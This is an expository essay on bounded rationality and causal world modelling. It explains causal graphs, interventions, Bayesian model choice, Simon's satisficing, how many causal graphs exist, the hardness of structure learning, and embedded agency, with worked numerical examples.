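# Bounded rationality and heuristic world modelling: why an agent cannot test all causal models and what it can still learn

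## What are causal models, and what does it mean for an agent to be bounded?

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents reason and choose when they have limited time, memory and information. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s while arguing against theories of rational choice that assume the agent knows every option and can work out every consequence. These limits restrict belief as well as choice, so the subject belongs to the theory of knowledge as much as to economics.

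Any agent needs a world model, meaning whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Prediction alone is sometimes enough, as when someone sees a falling barometer and takes an umbrella. But an agent that wants to change what happens has to know what causes what, because forcing the barometer's needle up will not prevent rain.

### Causal models

A causal model specifies which variables in a set directly influence which others, and how, so that one can work out the effects of intervening. For example, a model of a garden might have three yes-or-no variables for a given day: whether it rains, whether the sprinkler runs, and whether the grass gets wet. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, so an arrow runs from each of them to wet grass. A sensor usually keeps the sprinkler off in the rain, so a third arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler. The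 arrows alone make up the causal graph. It has no cycles, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

The full model also specifies how strongly each cause affects its effects. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The sprinkler runs on 50% of dry days and, because the sensor sometimes fails, on 10% of rainy ones. Rain alone wets the grass with probability 0.9, the sprinkler alone with probability 0.8, and both together with probability 0.98. With neither, the grass stays dry.

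Suppose a tenant looks out of the window and sees the sprinkler running. Rainy days with the sprinkler on make up 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of all days, and dry days with the sprinkler on make up 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, so the chance that it is raining is 3 in 38, or about 8%. If the tenant instead bypasses the sensor and switches the sprinkler on by hand, the chance of rain stays at 30%. The grass is wet with probability 0.81 if the tenant *sees* the sprinkler running and 0.85 if the tenant *sets* it running, because rain is more likely when the sprinkler is turned on regardless of the weather. The usual notation for these two probabilities is P(wet | on) and P(wet | do(on)).

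An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes modelling an intervention by replacing the rule that normally fixes the variable with the chosen value, leaving every other rule alone, and recalculating. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. Randomised trials try to do the same thing physically. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug for high blood pressure, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so their effects cannot be mistaken for the drug's.

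Even a good causal model leaves out most of the world. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, in which the height of the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The equations omit oxygen, although they hold only when there is enough of it. Whether one variable influences another *directly* also depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Adding soil moisture or water pressure to the garden model, for example, turns some of the single arrows into chains of two.

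Graphs are one of several notations for causal models. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparative introduction for researchers, identifies three main frameworks (potential outcomes, structural equations and directed acyclic graphs) and finds that they often lead to compatible or complementary insights. The advantage of graphs here is that we can count how many an agent would have to consider.

### The unbounded reasoner

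The tenant may not know which causal model is true of the garden. For an agent with no limits there is a standard answer, in three steps:

1. List every model that might be true.
2. Give each one a prior probability, and revise it in the light of the evidence.
3. For each available act, average the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the act with the highest average.

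The revision in step 2 follows Bayes' rule. For a model M and data D,

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose the tenant has narrowed the options to two models. In the timer model, there is no arrow from rain to the sprinkler, which runs on half of all days whatever the weather. In the sensor model, it runs on half of dry days but only 10% of rainy ones. Sensors are uncommon in the neighbourhood, so the tenant starts with a probability of 0.8 for the timer and 0.2 for the sensor. Then it rains for three days, and the sprinkler stays off throughout. The probability of this is 0.5³ = 0.125 under the timer model and 0.9³ = 0.729 under the sensor model. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.100 and 0.146, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.41 for the timer and 0.59 for the sensor, so the sensor model is now more probable. Dry days would not have changed the tenant's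 probabilities, because the sprinkler runs on half of them under both models.

Step 3 can still lead the agent to act on the less likely model. Suppose a new sensor costs $10 and would save $40 of water in a garden that has none. The garden probably has a sensor already, but the probability that it doesn't is 0.41, so the expected value of buying one is 0.41 × 40 − 10, or about $6.

A theorem also supports this ideal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising an expected value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. One condition is that the agent can rank any two gambles.

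### Description length and the universal mixture

The tenant took the two models and their priors from common sense. A fully general version of the ideal needs a rule for choosing both, and the best-known rule gives shorter models higher priors.

The description length of some data under a model is the number of bits needed to state the model, plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. An efficient code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an event of probability *p*, so likely events take fewer bits. In the garden, a rainy day with the sprinkler off takes 1 bit under the timer model and 0.15 bits under the sensor model. If the sensor model's extra arrow takes 10 more bits to state, that model gives the shorter total only after twelve such days, because it saves 0.85 bits on each. A Bayesian who sets each model's prior proportional to 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the model's length in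 bits, will start to prefer the sensor model at the same point, because adding code lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this idea as far as it goes. He let the hypotheses be computer programs, all of them. The universal mixture gives a string of observations *x* the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with *x* (on a machine set up so that no program in the sum is the beginning of another). Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, the reasoner compares the weight of *x* followed by a 0 with the weight of *x* followed by a 1. Programs whose output conflicts with the observations drop out of the sum, and among the survivors the short ones dominate. The lengths do depend on the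 programming language, though a change of language alters them by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator.

This definition replaces step 1 of the ideal with "all programs" and step 2 with a formula. Nobody can follow it exactly, because no computer can compute the exact sum.

### Simon's objection

Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that even much more modest versions of the ideal require too much of an agent. The agent must specify the exact nature of every outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. It must attach a definite pay-off to each outcome and put all the pay-offs in a single consistent order. It must also know which outcome each act will bring, or at least the probability of each possible outcome. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in choices that are at all complex, though he granted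 that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests.

Simon's alternative was to simplify the question by classing outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent examines options one after another and stops at the first that meets a set standard, which is called satisficing. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case, he might accept $16,000 even though he would prefer $25,000, because he never has both offers to choose between.

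The difficulty then becomes choosing the lowest price to accept. Simon also worked out the ideal answer, which is the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well from tomorrow on. Suppose the house will certainly sell for $15,000 on the last day, and each earlier day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000 or $20,000. On the day before the last, the seller should accept no less than $15,000. On the day before that, the minimum is $17,500, the average of a $20,000 offer tomorrow and the $15,000 fallback. The calculation is easy, but it requires nearly complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until somebody meets it, without computing any probabilities.

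Simon generalised the adjustment. The standard (the "aspiration level") rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so in the long run there is usually something to choose. A more persistent agent keeps its standard and looks for options it had not considered.

How much work this can save depends on the problem. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game. He estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100. The experiment was rough, as Simon acknowledged, with only two positions and one player. The method also relies on the fact that a fair share of winning positions in chess are recognisable as such.

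Many economists have replied that satisficing is just maximising with search costs included. Simon had anticipated this objection. If an agent knew the costs and benefits of further search, there would be an optimal amount of it, but agents generally don't know these things. The statistician Leonard Savage met a related problem in probability theory. Strictly applied, the theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize is worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected but could not prove that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

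Simon's answer to the economists shows only that agents must often do without the optimum. Whether they do well without it depends on their environment, the theme of Simon's 1956 sequel. In *Simon’s Models of My Life*, a blog post on Simon's autobiography, Collins quotes his later summary that fairly simple choice mechanisms could let an organism survive as it searched an uncertain "life maze" for the means to meet several needs that have no common measure. Simon thought this was the properly Darwinian view, since natural selection requires survivors to be fitter than their losing competitors, not the fittest possible.

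On this account, rationality is a fit between a limited mind and the structure of its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality gives the example of a bird in a place where many insects are on the plants and few are in flight. Picking insects off the leaves is a sensible policy there and chasing them through the air is a poor one, but the reverse might be true elsewhere. A heuristic is a procedure that saves computation or information and usually gives a good enough answer, without guaranteeing the best one. Whether a heuristic is good also depends on the environment in which it is used. There is a separate dispute about what standard to judge it by.

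### Three limits

A bounded agent is one whose limits keep it from making every inference its evidence permits. There are at least three kinds of limits, and an argument that relies on one kind may not apply to the others.

Chess is a pure case of limited *computation*. The rules are known and the board is in full view, so a player with unlimited computing power would need no further information to play perfectly. Everyday belief runs into the same wall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person who wants to make sure that 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. There are some 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to check, which would occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The entry describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2¹⁴⁰,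 the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.)

*Memory* limits what an agent can hold, however fast it thinks. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that human short-term memory has room for about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. People can remember more by grouping items. Eight unrelated words are hard to retain, but "yellow dog, red apples, catching frisbees, city park" is easy, because its eight words form four units. Grouping reduces description length on a small scale, and it likewise fails when there is no pattern to use, as with eight strings of random letters.

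The third limit is *data*. If it has not rained since the tenant moved in, no amount of thought or storage will settle whether the sprinkler has a sensor. Equally, more data would not make the universal mixture any easier to compute. Theorists of causation often set the data limit aside on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models, for instance, covers what one could infer about causes given perfect information about the probabilities, and treats estimating them from a finite sample as a real but separate problem.

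All three limits apply to every scientist, yet science contains statements of unlimited scope. Newton's law of gravitation covers every pair of masses in the universe. It fits on one line, and Newton arrived at it from the motions of a few planets and moons, the tides, and the fall of bodies near the ground. He could not have listed every rival law, let alone tested them all, and nobody would ever observe more than a tiny fraction of the masses it covers. The puzzle is how an agent that can examine so little comes to hold universal laws, and whether it is justified in holding them.

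## Why can an agent not test every causal model?

The simplest reason is that there are too many. Three variables, such as rain, the sprinkler and wet grass, already allow 25 causal graphs. In 1973 R. W. Robinson published a rule that gives the number of graphs for any number of variables. Weisstein, in *Acyclic Digraph*, states it as

$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k-1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, a_{n-k},$$

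where $a_n$ is the number of causal graphs on *n* variables and $a_0 = 1$.

The rule relies on the fact that every graph without cycles has at least one variable with no arrows into it. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick *k* variables for this role. Each of them may or may not send an arrow to each of the other *n* − *k*, which gives $2^{k(n-k)}$ possibilities, and the others form a smaller causal graph among themselves. This counts some graphs more than once, because several variables in a graph may have no arrows into them. The alternating signs remove the duplicates. One variable has one graph, and two have three (an arrow either way, or none). For three variables,

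$$a_3 = 3 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 3 \;-\; 3 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 1 \;+\; 1 = 36 - 12 + 1 = 25.$$

Five variables allow 29,281 acyclic causal graphs and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, according to *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A computer that examined a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years for ten variables and about a million for eleven.

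An agent might try to shorten the list of causal models by assuming that nothing has more than a few direct causes. Orden (2026), in *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes*, counts the graphs in which no variable has more than three direct causes. For ten variables, this still leaves about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ graphs. The restriction reduces the count slightly less than removing one variable would, since twelve variables with the restriction still have more graphs than eleven without it.

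| Variables | All graphs | Time at a billion a second | At most three direct causes each | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | under a second | 26,566 | under a second |
| 8 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 13 minutes | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 130 years | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 year |
| 11 | 3.2 × 10²² | 1 million years | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 880 years |
| 12 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 17 billion years | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 million years |

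Kuipers, Suter and Moffa (2018) point out in *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* that 21 variables can form roughly as many graphs as there are atoms in the observable universe. Each graph specifies only the arrows between variables, and the strengths of those arrows can be set in infinitely many ways.

### One experiment can eliminate many graphs

The number of possible graphs is an obstacle only if the agent has to deal with each graph separately. If every yes-or-no answer ruled out half of the remaining graphs, 62 answers would be enough to identify one of the 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

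An agent can also score many graphs together. Under common assumptions about the priors, a graph's probability given the data is proportional to a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its direct causes. For ten variables, every graph's product is built from the same 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible factors. Kuipers and colleagues describe Friedman and Koller's method, which uses this to score every graph compatible with a given ordering of the variables. For ten variables, one ordering covers about 35 trillion graphs and takes 1,023 factor evaluations. The 130 years in the table therefore apply only to a naive agent that scores graphs one at a time.

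Experiments are more powerful still. Suppose the tenant bypasses the sensor and flips a coin each morning to decide whether the sprinkler runs. The sprinkler turns out to be independent of the rain, meaning that knowing about one does not change the probability of the other, so the sprinkler does not cause rain. The grass is wet more often when the sprinkler runs, whatever the weather, so there is an arrow from the sprinkler to wet grass. Rain and wet grass are also associated, and the arrow between them must run from rain to grass, because otherwise the sprinkler would have affected the rain through the grass. Only two of the 25 graphs are left, one with an arrow from rain to the sprinkler and one without. The coin flips cannot distinguish them, since they cut the sprinkler off from its usual causes. But if the tenant reconnects the sensor and just watches, rain and the sprinkler turn out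 to be associated, so the graph with that arrow is the correct one.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines 2012, dating from 2005) shows that if an experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough to find the causal graph on *N* variables, and in the worst case that many are necessary. Ten variables would take four experiments, and a thousand would take ten.

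Four experiments can be enough to find the arrows among fifteen variables. For any two variables, A and B, an experiment that randomises A but not B reveals whether there is an arrow from A to B. An experiment that randomises neither reveals whether there is an arrow between them, but perhaps not which way it points. Two experiments settle the pair if one randomises A but not B and the other either does the reverse or randomises neither. Suppose each variable has its own pattern of being randomised or left alone over the four experiments, and no variable is randomised every time. There are fifteen such patterns, enough for fifteen variables. Any two patterns differ somewhere, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair without the other. Because the variable it randomises is left alone in some other experiment, that experiment must either do the reverse or leave both alone,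 which settles the pair.

The saving depends on randomising many variables together. With 64 variables, the worst case takes 7 experiments if the experimenter can randomise any number at once, 19 if at most eight, and 63 if only one.

So the size of the list does not stop an agent from finding the right model. But Eberhardt and colleagues make some strong assumptions. They assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and no feedback, that the sample is unbiased, and that each experiment yields enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. They also assume that the experimenter can randomise any variable, whereas the tenant cannot randomise the rain.

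### What watching leaves open

An agent that can only observe may be unable to tell which causal graph is correct, however much data it collects, because different graphs can imply exactly the same independences.

Suppose atmospheric pressure is low on 40% of days. A barometer's needle reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and it rains on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The true graph is a fork, with arrows from pressure to the needle and from pressure to rain. A rival graph is a chain, in which the needle affects the pressure and the pressure affects the rain. In both graphs, the needle and the rain are associated but independent given the pressure, so an agent that knows the pressure learns nothing more about rain from the needle.

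The chain can match the fork's probabilities exactly. Write *x* for the needle, *z* for the pressure and *y* for the rain. Then

$$\underbrace{P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)}_{\text{fork}} \;=\; \underbrace{P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z)}_{\text{chain}},$$

because P(z)P(x|z) and P(x)P(z|x) are two ways of writing the probability of *x* and *z* together. No record of the three variables, however long, can favour either graph. They disagree only about interventions. If the tenant forces the needle down, the chance of rain stays at 34% according to the fork, but rises to 61% according to the chain.

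Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) contrasts the fork and the chain with the collider, in which two causes share an effect. The causes are independent but become associated once the effect is known. If the sprinkler had no sensor, for example, it would be independent of the rain, but wet grass on a day when the sprinkler had been off would mean that it had rained. No fork or chain can produce this pattern, so an observer can recognise a collider without intervening. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link.

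By this rule, the 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. The graph of the tenant's garden is in the largest class, which contains the six graphs that link all three pairs of variables. Someone who only watched the garden, without touching it, could never tell which of the six was correct.

### How many tests does it take?

Where observation can distinguish between graphs, it does so through tests of independence. Any two variables might be independent given any subset of the others, so with *n* variables there are

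$$\binom{n}{2} \times 2^{\,n-2}$$

possible tests. This comes to 11,520 for ten variables, which is no trouble for a computer, and about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ for fifty.

Most of these tests are usually unnecessary. The best-known way to avoid them is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link as soon as it finds the pair independent. It tests linked pairs first with no other variables held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. If a variable ends up with *K* neighbours, the algorithm must run at least *K* × 2^(*K*−1) tests. Kuipers and colleagues put the practical limit at 25 to 30 neighbours in the best case, and much lower in the worst.

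Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, show that the number of conditional independence tests needed depends on *s* rather than on how many neighbours a variable has. Here *s* is the size of the largest group of variables that are all directly linked to one another by arrows whose directions observation cannot settle. A variable can have hundreds of neighbours while *s* is only two. Their algorithm needs at most about *p*^*s* tests for *p* variables (up to a constant factor in the exponent). They also prove that no method based on such tests can use fewer than 2^*s* − *s* − 1, which is over a million for a group of twenty.

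The lower limit is the number of ways to choose which members of the group to hold fixed while leaving at least two out, which is 2^*s* − *s* − 1. If an algorithm runs fewer tests than this, there is some selection W that it never tried. Observation cannot settle the directions within the group, so one of the equivalent graphs puts a variable *u* first, then the members of W, then another variable *v*. If the arrow from *u* to *v* were deleted, only tests that hold fixed W and no other members of the group could detect the change. The algorithm ran none of these tests, so it cannot tell whether the arrow is there.

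Franquesa Monés and colleagues tried two versions of their algorithm on measurements of the noise from an aircraft wing section. With six variables, there were 240 possible tests. The two versions ran 46 and 50 of them, while PC ran 104. But both versions wrongly inferred that another variable influenced the wing's angle to the air, which the experimenters had set themselves. PC avoided this mistake. The researchers suggest that a hidden common cause could mislead their algorithm in this way.

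Knowing the order of events helps an agent much more than a better algorithm. If the agent knows an order in which causes come before their effects, one test per pair of variables is enough, which makes 45 tests for ten variables.

### Influences that cancel

All of these methods take independence as a sign that there is no arrow. This is safe only if the graph is *faithful* to the probabilities, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence.

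Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the example of a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B, with the two effects cancelling out. Suppose each unit of A's activity raises B by 2 units, each unit of B raises C by 3, and each unit of A directly lowers C by 6. Then

$$C = 3(2A + \text{noise}_B) - 6A + \text{noise}_C = 3\,\text{noise}_B + \text{noise}_C,$$

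and C is independent of A. The PC algorithm would remove the link between A and C. It would then see two independent variables that are both linked to B, take B for a collider, and conclude that C influences B, which is the wrong way round.

The traditional defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have zero probability if causal strengths were drawn at random from a continuous range. There are two good replies. First, an agent with limited data cannot tell exact cancellation from near cancellation, which is not rare. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 random models with ten variables each, compared the results of independence tests with what the true graphs implied, and found that apparent violations of faithfulness were very common. Second, Mazaheri and colleagues argue that the strengths are not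 random. Evolution favours organisms that stay stable when something goes wrong, and engineers design control systems to do the same, so we should expect cancellation in living things and machines.

Jahn and colleagues respond with a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm tries holding more combinations of variables fixed, and marks a link's direction as ambiguous when the tests conflict. They assume linear relationships, normally distributed noise, no hidden common causes, and a much weaker form of faithfulness. The expected share of false links is then at most (Δ + 1)α + *p*, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level of the tests, and *p* is the chance that a preliminary step misses a link. With three neighbours, α = 0.02 and *p* = 0.01, the limit is 9%.

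However, the algorithm's output may cover many graphs, and the limit applies only to the one closest to the truth. On data from a laboratory light tunnel with 11 variables and a known causal graph, the algorithm left many causal directions ambiguous. An agent can also avoid assuming faithfulness, but only by running every possible test.

Mazaheri and colleagues rely on interventions instead. In the gene example, knocking out A has no effect on C, but it does change B, because only one path leads from A to B and no other path can cancel the effect. The experimenter can then hold B fixed by intervention and knock out A as well. C now changes, which reveals the direct arrow from A to C. The method assumes only that intervening on a variable changes the direct effects that it reaches by a single path. Any variable that has effects has at least one of these.

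The number of interventions needed for this tolerance grows with the square of the number of variables, so ten variables might need about a hundred, compared with the four experiments of Eberhardt and colleagues. Many of these interventions also have to fix several variables at once. If the experimenter can fix only a few, they cannot distinguish some direct arrows from indirect influence along several routes. The method has so far been tested only in simulations, because no real datasets with interventions on this scale exist.

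### Small samples and hidden causes

An independence test on real data can give the wrong answer, and it gets weaker as it holds more variables fixed. With ten yes-or-no variables, a test that holds eight fixed divides the data into 256 groups. A thousand observations would put only about four in each group, which is too few to detect any but the strongest associations.

One error can also lead to others. Averin and colleagues explain that when a test wrongly finds independence, the algorithm removes a true link and may then misdirect other arrows, because it works out directions from the remaining links. The PC algorithm is especially prone to this because it only removes links. If a weak but real link has a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of surviving them all. Kuipers and colleagues report that the algorithm tends to find only a fraction of the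 true links.

Hidden causes are a different problem, which more data will not remove. Suppose the tenant records when their own lawn and the neighbour's are wet, but does not record the weather. The lawns tend to be wet on the same days, so a method that assumes no hidden common causes will draw a link between them. More cautious methods allow for hidden causes and leave the nature of the link open. The count at the start of this section also assumed a fixed list of variables, as Robinson's rule requires. If there may be unlisted variables, any graph can gain another hidden cause, so the number of candidates has no limit.

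Interventions can get around this too, in principle. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables via Single-Target Interventions* (2026) describes an algorithm that recovers the graph on the observed variables despite hidden causes and biased selection (as when a hospital's records include only people ill enough to be admitted). It intervenes on one variable at a time and needs at most 5*d*²/2 tests for *d* variables, or 250 for ten variables. No method of this type can always succeed with fewer than *d*(*d* − 1)/2 tests, or 45 for ten variables. These counts assume that every test gives the right answer, so small samples remain a problem.

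### Finding the simplest graph is hard even with perfect data

Suppose the agent has unlimited data and an oracle that instantly tells it whether any two variables are independent given any others. The agent wants only the simplest graph that can reproduce the probabilities exactly, meaning the one that needs the fewest numbers to specify the strengths of its links. With enough data, this graph scores best on nearly every criterion in use, including description length.

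In *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (2012, dating from 2003), Chickering, Meek and Heckerman prove that finding the best graph is NP-hard even with a large sample of data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even if the agent considers only graphs in which no variable has more than three direct causes.

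The proof shows that an agent able to find the simplest graph quickly could also quickly solve a puzzle already known to be hard. In the puzzle, we have a map of one-way streets and want to know whether closing at most *k* of them would make it impossible to drive in a circle. Chickering and colleagues turn the map into a learning problem as follows:

1. Each junction becomes a variable, and each street becomes seven more variables plus a hidden one.
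2. The hidden variable creates an association between two of the street's visible variables. A graph on the visible variables alone can reproduce this only with an arrow between those two.
3. If the arrow points one way, it leaves an unbroken path of arrows along the street and adds 16 numbers to the model. If it points the other way, it breaks the path and adds 18.
4. A causal graph cannot contain a cycle, so every circular route must include at least one broken street. Each break costs two extra numbers, so the simplest graph breaks as few streets as possible.

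For example, three streets that form a single loop become 24 visible variables. The simplest graph without a cycle needs 656 numbers. A graph with no breaks would need only 654, but it would contain a cycle.

The number of possible graphs has little to do with how hard it is to find the best one. A tree is a graph that joins all the variables without any loops, even if we ignore the directions of the arrows. Fifty variables can form 50⁴⁸ trees, or about 10⁸¹, yet an algorithm can find the best one quickly because it can build that tree piece by piece. If the tree must also be a single unbranched line, there are only about 10⁶⁴ candidates, but finding the best is NP-hard.

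Chickering and colleagues describe two cases in which finding the simplest graph is also easy. In one, some graph on the observed variables exactly matches the independences in the data, and the agent knows a limit on the number of direct causes. In the other, the agent knows the causal order, and some graph that may include hidden variables matches exactly. Franquesa Monés and colleagues assume an exact match, which is why they can say that their problem is not NP-hard when each variable has few neighbours. The hidden variables in the street puzzle rule out such a match. Chickering and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold in most real situations, although they add that the algorithms often work well anyway.

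### Does approximation help?

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij dispute a claim they had often met in cognitive science, that a real agent only has to come close to the unbounded ideal. Their example is a task that comes up even after the agent has found its model. Given some observations and a network of probabilities, the agent has to find the most probable combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. A doctor, for instance, might want to know which combination of diseases best explains a patient's symptoms.

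Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding a combination whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low, is NP-hard. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that computing the probabilities of individual variables is also intractable in general, whether exactly or by sampling.

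These theorems are about the worst case. Every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may be rare, and people who write approximate algorithms often find that they run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues accept this, but argue that the algorithms do well on the kinds of problem for which the computation is tractable. An exact method would also be fast on some of these, such as networks whose connections are nearly tree-like. So someone who claims that a mind approximates the ideal still has to say which features of the mind's problems make them easy.

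I think this conclusion is correct, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Approximation fails as a general remedy, but an agent that only meets nearly tree-like problems may not need one.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) gives some evidence on typical cases by analysing random graphs instead of the worst possible ones. The experimenter intervenes on randomly chosen single variables, and hidden causes are allowed. In dense graphs, where any two variables have a fixed chance of being linked, the expected share of arrows with the wrong direction shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. In sparse graphs, where each variable keeps roughly the same number of links, the share becomes more predictable but does not necessarily shrink. The analysis assumes the agent can find the best-scoring causal order, so it shows how much the data leave undecided,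 not how long the computation takes. The causal graphs that agents meet in practice are not random draws, and whether they are mostly easy or mostly hard depends on the environment.

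## Why can an agent not hold a complete model of its world?

If the engineer who installed the sprinkler explained how it works, the tenant would not have to search for the right causal graph. But a complete model would also have to track the state of the world, and memory limits how much of that state an agent can store.

An agent with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* internal states. If its surroundings can be in more states than that, some different situations must leave the agent in the same state, and it will treat them alike. Suppose the tenant can spare 20 bits for the garden, enough for about a million states. Recording whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran takes 2 bits a day, so a 30-day record takes 60 bits and has about 10¹⁸ possible versions. On average, a trillion of these must share each memory state. But if the days are independent of one another, a tally of the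 four kinds of day predicts the future as well as the full record does, and it takes only 13 bits.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter imagines an agent that sees through a video camera. Each exchange with the world takes about 2¹⁶ bits, and the agent lives for about 2³² exchanges. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible exchanges, so almost none will ever happen, and the agent cannot count on any happening twice. Remembering every past exchange would therefore help little unless the agent could also find patterns in them.

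*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) shows that the best way for an agent with limited memory to learn depends on how many states the world could be in. If there are far fewer states than its memory can hold, the best method is almost Bayesian. Otherwise, the best method differs significantly from Bayesian learning, and habits such as ignoring correlations or staying overconfident can be optimal.

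### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

The agent is also part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent and so could not fit inside its head.

This might suggest that self-description is impossible, because the model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on forever. But a text can describe itself completely without any such series. For example:

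> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it ends up writing the instruction itself. In the 1930s the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, that any computer program can include a way to obtain its own full code and use it in calculations.

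Predicting oneself is harder. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will look at the map and deliberately build something else, so no map can be right. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who can predict each other face the same problem. They can solve it by choosing each move at random with probability one third, since neither can exploit this strategy even when both know it. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle extends this solution to agents in general, but the agents then need unlimited processing power.

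An agent can store its own code, and randomising can remove the paradoxes of prediction. The larger obstacles are the size of the rest of the world and the time it takes to predict what it will do.

John Conway's Game of Life is a simple world that illustrates this. It is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules would fit in almost any agent's memory. But predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing the current states of nine cells, and predicting it 100 steps ahead requires knowing 40,401. Working through those 100 steps cell by cell takes about 1.3 million updates, whereas the grid updates all its cells at once. An agent built out of cells would fall behind the grid unless it found a shortcut, because each step of its calculation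 takes at least one step of the grid.

An agent could therefore know the true physics and the starting conditions and still know only roughly what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. An agent that cannot work out how probable a model makes the evidence cannot apply Bayes' rule, because it does not know how much to change its confidence in the model.

### The big world hypothesis

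Machine-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the *big world hypothesis* in a 2024 paper. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it, the hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It cannot perceive the whole state of the world or represent the best action for every state. The Canadian research institute Amii (2023), summarising an earlier talk by Javed, described the hypothesis as implying that the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

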